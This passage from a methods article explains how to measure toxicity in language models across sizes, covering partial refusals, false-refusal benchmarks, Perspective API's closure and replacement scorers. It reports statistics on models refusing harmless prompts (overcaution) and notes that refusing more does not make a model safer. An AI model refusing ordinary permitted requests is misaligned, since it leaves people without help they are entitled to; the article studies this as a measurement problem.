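Many responses are neither full answers nor plain refusals. A model may say it won't help and then provide what the user asked for, or it may give a warning and then a partial answer. Li and colleagues labelled each response by what it provided, regardless of what the model claimed to be doing. They classified 17% as full compliance and 4% as partial compliance. On average, 39% of refusals included something else useful, such as safer information.

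How researchers count partial refusals can matter more than the difference between two models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with prompts about biological research, the refusal rate was 31.5% including trials without a usable response, and 47.3% when partial compliance was also included. Researchers can calculate the answered-only toxicity rate twice, counting partial refusals first as answers and then as refusals. If the model sizes rank differently, the result depends on the definition of a refusal.

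In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, a filter blocked the output before anyone could score it, and the provider's service returned an error instead of a response. A blocked output protects the user as a refusal does, but it comes from the service around the model rather than the model itself. This can distort a size comparison if researchers run the small model on their own machines and use the large one through a company's service.

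Dropping blocked outputs from the data makes the distortion hard to see. Suppose a large model would produce 20 toxic outputs in 1,000, and a filter blocks 15 of them. Without those 15, the toxicity rate is 5 in 985, or 0.5%, although the model's own rate is 2%. Researchers should therefore put blocked outputs in their own category. They should include these outputs in the total when measuring what users see, but they can't use them to judge how toxic the model's answers are.

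Some outputs can also go unscored. Li and colleagues couldn't classify 0.5% of responses because the judge refused. Lyu and Rahmani had a language model label 200 prompts, and eight labels were unusable. All eight were for self-harm prompts marked as harmful, so leaving them out would have removed only difficult cases. Even a few missing scores can matter when toxicity rates are below 1%.

### Tests for false refusals

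A low toxicity rate is less impressive if the model also refuses harmless requests, and several tests measure how often this happens. For *Llama 2*, Meta wrote 210 prompts that looked unsafe but weren't. As Meta added more safety training data, the share of these prompts that the model refused rose from 15% to 27%.

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). People wrote these by hand, in ten groups of 25. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, to test whether a model can tell the difference.

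The hard version of OR-Bench is larger, with 1,319 prompts. A language model wrote toxic requests and then rewrote each one as five safe requests that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This method is quick, but some of the prompts are questionable. One is a question about how to process large amounts of money without raising suspicion, and refusing to answer it isn't clearly a mistake.

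*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts. This rate had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03), so a model that refuses many harmless prompts is not necessarily safer.

Deniz and colleagues reported false refusals and toxicity for several sizes of two model families. They used 946 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and counted an output as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The toxicity rates below are 100% minus their published "safe" scores. The XSTest score counts both safe prompts answered and unsafe prompts refused, so a model that refused everything would still score 44%.

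| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered | XSTest score | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.0% | 89.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.2% | 89.3% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 93.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9% | 79.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.2% | 90.0% | 7.4% |

Deniz and colleagues conclude that larger size is important for avoiding false refusals, because Llama 3.2 3B did better overall than the 1B version and Qwen2.5 14B did better than 7B. But the 8B Llama answered far fewer OR-Bench prompts than the 3B, though the 8B comes from a slightly earlier version of the family. The 1B and 3B models also had the same score on XSTest.

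Among the three Llama models, those that answered more OR-Bench prompts also had higher toxicity rates, so the 1B model may look the least toxic partly because it refuses more often. But two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the Qwen models don't fit the pattern.

Deniz and colleagues don't report how many of the toxicity prompts each model refused. If the Llamas had refused them as often as they refused the OR-Bench prompts, their toxicity rates on the prompts they answered would be 11.7% at 1B, 10.0% at 3B and 10.6% at 8B, and the smallest model would go from least to most toxic. Their actual refusal rates were probably different, because RealToxicityPrompts consists of unfinished sentences and OR-Bench consists of requests.

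## How should model sizes be compared once Perspective has closed?

Researchers who compare model sizes after Perspective closes on 31 December 2026 should score every output with one fixed version of another scorer and have people label a sample from each model. They cannot rescore old outputs with Perspective after that date, and none of the main replacements measures exactly the same thing. An archive of Perspective scores can help relate old results to new ones, but a relationship based on comments written by people may not hold for text from language models.

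### What is lost when Perspective closes?

The closure notice from Perspective API offers no help with migration. It set February 2026 as the deadline for requesting access or a higher usage limit, so probably only existing users can still score text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the free limit as one request a second. At that rate, scoring 40,000 outputs takes about 11 hours, so existing users who have stored their outputs can still rescore a typical study before the end of the year.

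After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with it to check whether a result depends on classifier drift. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of OpenAI's davinci models, the apparent reduction in toxicity from training disappeared. If someone finds in 2027 that another model family's outputs were also scored on different dates, they won't be able to correct the comparison this way.

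Old scores will still have some uses, such as comparing models that a team scored at about the same time. If the team published the score of each output, other researchers can recalculate the results with a different threshold or compare average scores. They can't do either if the team published only toxicity rates.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions, annotation guidelines and remaining score distributions. With the models, researchers could rescore old outputs after Perspective closes, but the closure notice doesn't mention a release.

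### What can an archive of old scores do?

Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets with Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the results. They obtained scores for 5,897,618 of the 6,162,826 records, or 95.7%. Most of the rest were in languages Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each entry contains scores for toxicity and five related attributes, the time of the request and an identifier for the text. Users have to download the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

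RealToxicityPrompts is in the archive, so it now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Comparing the 2023 and 2026 scores would show how much Perspective changed after Pozzobon and colleagues' study. ToxiGen isn't in the archive.

Perspective doesn't report which version produced a score, so the archive can only record when each score was requested. An update during the three months of scoring could have gone unnoticed. But two German-language datasets in the archive, GAHD and AustroTox, were each scored twice. If the two scorings were on different days, comparing them could reveal an update between those dates.

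Researchers can use the archive to link Perspective to a new scorer. They first run the new scorer on the archived texts, so that every text has two scores. They then group the texts by new score and calculate the share of each group that Perspective scored above 0.5. If g(s) is that share for texts with a new score of s, the toxicity rate that Perspective would have given a set of n model outputs is roughly

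estimated Perspective rate = (1 / n) × Σᵢ g(sᵢ)

Suppose the new scorer gives 9,800 of 10,000 outputs a score near 0.05 and the other 200 a score near 0.7. If Perspective flagged 0.2% of the archived texts that the new scorer rates near 0.05 and 60% of those it rates near 0.7, the estimated share of outputs Perspective would have flagged is (9,800 × 0.002 + 200 × 0.6) / 10,000, or about 1.4%.

This figure estimates what Perspective would have reported in the summer of 2026, including its mistakes. Comparing it with a rate from 2021 would require a second link between the 2021 and 2026 versions of Perspective. The different sets of scores for RealToxicityPrompts could help researchers build that link.

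### Why might a link based on human comments fail?

The calculation assumes that Perspective was equally likely to flag any two texts with the same new score, even if a person wrote one and a language model wrote the other. Much of the archive is human comments, and almost a third of its records come from one dataset, CivilComments.

Suppose the new scorer gives each of 100 answers from a preference-trained model a score of 0.6, and Perspective flagged 70% of archived comments with that score. The link between the two scorers predicts that Perspective would have flagged 70 of the answers. But if most of the answers discuss prejudice politely, Perspective might have flagged only 20. The base model's outputs may be more like online comments, in which case the link would be more accurate for them. The estimated toxicity rate would then be too high after training but about right before it, so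 the reduction would look too small.

Perspective's errors appear to vary greatly between language models. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six models write about 34 identity groups, with and without jailbreak prompts. People labelled each of the 7,838 non-refusals as hateful or non-hateful. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. One likely reason is that 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

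These error rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because jailbreak prompts can produce unusual amounts of swearing. The labels also concern hate speech, so a friendly sentence full of swearwords could be rude without counting as hateful. A link could still work if the new scorer made the same mistakes as Perspective on the same texts, but researchers would need to test that.

The best test is to score the same model outputs with both Perspective and its replacement before Perspective closes, since it can't score new outputs afterwards. A researcher can sample outputs from the base and trained models at each size, use the small models' outputs to estimate how the two scorers' results are related, and check whether that relationship predicts Perspective's results for the large models. If it doesn't, the relationship has to be estimated separately for each model.

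### Which scorers could replace Perspective?

The main candidates to replace Perspective differ in whether researchers can keep using the same version, how they define toxicity, and how much evidence there is that they are accurate.

| Scorer | Fixed version | Definition | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Possible with a downloaded file | Close to Perspective's | Strong on online comments |
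| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Possible while OpenAI hosts it | 13 categories, including hate and harassment | Uneven across categories |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Possible with a downloaded file and a saved policy prompt | Set by the policy prompt | Needs testing for each policy |
| Prompted judge models | Possible with a downloaded model and a saved prompt | Set by the prompt | Good on average, but uneven across models |

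Detoxify's definition of toxicity is the closest to Perspective's. The company Unitary trained it on comments from three public Jigsaw competitions, and the people who labelled those comments used almost the same description of toxicity as Perspective's. On the first competition's test set, Detoxify had an average 98.6% chance of ranking a comment that belonged in a toxicity category above one that didn't. This result is weak evidence of how many harmless model outputs Detoxify would flag at a threshold of 0.5.

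Researchers need to record exactly which Detoxify file they use. According to Unitary's model page, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from Unitary's own software. Unitary has also replaced the model it distributes under the name "unbiased", raising the test score from 93.64 to 93.74. As with Perspective, a small change in test score doesn't guarantee that toxicity rates stayed the same.

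OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free hosted service. Hartmann and colleagues criticise it for offering only one name, omni-moderation-latest, because the model behind that name may change. However, OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, for users who want consistent behaviour. Requesting that version solves much of the problem until OpenAI withdraws it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that users who rely on its scores may need to recalibrate. It has already made one large change, announcing a replacement based on GPT-4o in 2024 (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*).

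OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no category for general rudeness. Its hate category covers hate based on protected characteristics such as race and religion, and its harassment category covers harassing language towards any target. A swearword aimed at nobody fits neither. OpenAI also warns that the endpoint can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content, so researchers should identify refusals separately.

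OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy as the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of texts flagged for a category that belong in it, and the area summarizes precision across a range of thresholds, with a maximum of 1. The scores were 0.832 for harassment, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores depend on how common each category was in the test data, and researchers can't convert them into the sensitivity and specificity they need to correct a toxicity rate. The tests date from September 2024 and don't cover newer datasets.

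Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open-weight guard models. Researchers give them a written policy describing what to flag, which can be general rudeness, prejudice against groups or both. This is more flexible than Perspective's fixed definition, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that it leaves the definition to whoever writes the policy. Two studies that use the same guard model with different policies use different scorers. A guard model's results on a broad safety test don't show how accurate it is with a policy about toxicity alone.

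General-purpose language models can also act as judges. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which proprietary models detected toxic content significantly better than Perspective. Those models were still only 70–73% accurate, and Llama 2 was 63% accurate. Newer judges are probably better, but a judge that mislabels even 5% of answers is too inaccurate to measure toxicity rates near 1% unless its errors are corrected for.

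*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer judge, GPT-5-mini, on HateBench's texts. GPT-5-mini matched 86.4% of the human labels, about as well as the best classifier in the original study. However, it labelled 748 of the roughly 4,200 non-hateful texts as hateful, a false-alarm rate of about 18%. Its labels differed from the human ones for 6.2% of the texts from GPT-3.5 and 28.9% of those from OPT, an older Meta model. The human labellers had also agreed with one another least about OPT's texts, so some of these differences may reflect ambiguous writing.

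For most new studies, a downloaded classifier is the best main scorer because other researchers can run the same file years later. Detoxify is the natural choice for general rudeness and ToxiGen-RoBERTa for prejudice against groups. A judge model is worth adding when answers are long or their meaning depends on the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version records, alongside human labels where possible. They also argue that a scorer should be independent of the models it evaluates, which is a reason to avoid using only Llama Guard to compare Llama models.

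### Judge models and their prompts can drift too

A judge model's labels can change, as Perspective's did, when a company updates or withdraws a hosted model. They can also change when researchers edit the prompt. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of non-toxic answers, mostly because they quote prejudice in order to reject it. A researcher tells the judge in the prompt not to flag such answers, and the rate falls to 0.5%. The new prompt is better, but it removes 45 flags among 9,000 non-toxic answers. If the researcher used the old prompt for the small model and the new one for the large model, the 45 fewer flags would look like an effect of model size.

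If the judge model's words are sampled at random, it may label the same answer differently on a second run. Researchers also need a rule for judge responses that don't contain a valid label. Becker and colleagues had to label 124 texts themselves because GPT-5-mini hadn't returned one of the three permitted labels. Of these, 70 (56%) were hateful, compared with 31% of the full set, so dropping them would have removed a disproportionate number of hateful texts.

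Researchers should save the judge's exact version, its full prompt, its sampling settings and the code that turns its response into a label. If any of these changes, they need to score every model again.

Even a judge that never changes can be less accurate on some models than others. In a sample of 100 texts from each model, GPT-5-mini's labels matched human labels for every text from two recent OpenAI models but differed for 36% of those from OPT. For GPT-4, all the disagreements were refusals that the judge had labelled as non-hateful answers, which would lower the measured rate of hateful text among answers.

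### A procedure for comparing model sizes

The comparison should include the base and preference-trained models at every size, all run with the same prompts and sampling settings. Researchers should save every prompt and output, along with the model versions, settings and dates. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* stored its prompts, outputs and Perspective's full responses.

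Generating the outputs again later is a poor substitute for the originals. When Becker and colleagues repeated HateBench's procedure, the number of hateful texts from GPT-3.5 fell from 1,079 to 455, and its refusals rose from 335 to 1,043. They attribute the change to OpenAI's service, where only one of the two jailbreak prompts still worked. Refusals from Vicuna, an open model, fell from 693 to 201 even though both teams used the same version, and Becker and colleagues couldn't determine why.

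Researchers should then score all the outputs with one fixed scorer, at a threshold chosen in advance. They should also score a fixed set of control texts at the start and end of the study and whenever they add a model. If the scorer is a downloaded classifier, the control scores should stay the same apart from tiny rounding differences. A larger change would suggest that the classifier file or software version had changed.

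The control set has to be large enough to reveal small changes. Suppose an update causes a scorer to flag an additional 0.5% of non-toxic texts. The chance that no label changes is 61% with 100 non-toxic control texts and under 1% with 1,000. Comparing scores rather than labels can reveal a change sooner, because a score can move without crossing the threshold.

People should then sort a random sample of outputs from each base and trained model, plus extra high-scoring outputs, into toxic answers, non-toxic answers and refusals, without knowing which model produced them. Researchers should report all three counts for every model, with a separate count for blocked outputs.

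A logistic regression can then estimate how the effect of training differs between sizes. For two sizes, the model is

log odds of a toxic output = a + b × large + c × trained + d × (large × trained)

Here "large" is 1 for the large models and 0 for the small ones, and "trained" is 1 for the preference-trained models and 0 for the base models. The coefficient c is the change in log odds from training the small model, and c + d is the change from training the large model. The difference, d, is the interaction between size and training. A negative d means training reduced toxicity more in the large model.

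Researchers should fit the regression once to all outputs, to measure what users see, and once to answers alone. With three or more sizes, they can replace "large" with the logarithm of the parameter count. This assumes a steady trend, so they should also report the result for each size. If a model has no toxic outputs, d has no finite estimate, and they need harder prompts or more outputs.

Because outputs to the same prompt tend to be similar, researchers should cluster the standard errors by prompt. One way is to draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all the outputs to each prompt together. They then recalculate d and repeat the process perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for d. If they include the labelled outputs in the draws and repeat the correction for classifier errors each time, the interval also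 accounts for uncertainty in the human labels.

### An example with refusals, classifier errors and a change of scorer

In this invented example, a small and a large preference-trained model each respond to the same 10,000 prompts. The small model refuses 4,000, and 1% of its 6,000 answers are toxic. The large model refuses 1,000, and 0.8% of its 9,000 answers are toxic. The scorer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995 on answers, and it never flags a refusal. The flagged counts are expected averages, so they include fractions.

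| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Non-toxic answers | 5,940 | 8,928 |
| Toxic answers | 60 | 72 |
| Toxic answers flagged | 48.0 | 57.6 |
| Non-toxic answers flagged | 29.7 | 44.6 |
| Measured toxicity rate, all outputs | 0.78% | 1.02% |
| Measured toxicity rate, answers only | 1.30% | 1.14% |
| Corrected toxicity rate, answers only | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The large model produces 20% more toxic outputs than the small one (72 compared with 60), but its measured toxicity rate for all outputs is about 32% higher. The measured gap is wider because the large model also gives almost 3,000 more non-toxic answers, and the scorer wrongly flags about 15 of them as toxic.

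Now suppose the small model's score comes from an older version of the scorer with a specificity of 0.990. That version wrongly flags 59.4 of the small model's answers instead of 29.7, so the measured rate rises to 1.07%. The small model then looks more toxic than the large one, although neither model's outputs have changed.

Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the current scorer's rates among answers gives 1.0% for the small model and 0.8% for the large one. Applying it to the rates for all outputs would give 0.35% and 0.66%, which are too low because the scorer never flags refusals, so its false-alarm rate applies only to answers. The true rates for all outputs are 0.60% and 0.72%. Correcting the older scorer's result with the current scorer's specificity would also be wrong, giving the small model a rate of 1.62%.

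Chance could explain the remaining gap of 0.2 percentage points between the corrected rates. Even with perfect labels and independent outputs, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.1 to 0.5 points. If the models were equally toxic when they answered, a gap of at least 0.2 points would still appear in about one comparison in five. The scorer's errors increase the margin of error from 0.3 to about 0.45 points, even if the researcher knows the scorer's sensitivity and specificity exactly.

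To estimate the effect of training, suppose both base models answered all 10,000 prompts and 20% of their outputs were toxic. With perfect labels, d is −0.23 among answers (95% interval −0.58 to 0.13), which suggests that training helped the large model more. For all outputs, d is 0.18 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.53), which suggests that it helped the small model more. However, both intervals include zero. The small model may also have refused the most provocative prompts, so the researcher should repeat the comparison on prompts that both trained models answered.

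With perfect labels, a study would need about 50,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between toxicity rates of 1% and 0.8% among answers. With the imperfect scorer, it would need about 105,000. If harder prompts raised the rates to 10% and 8% without changing how often the models refused, about 4,500 prompts per model would be enough with perfect labels.
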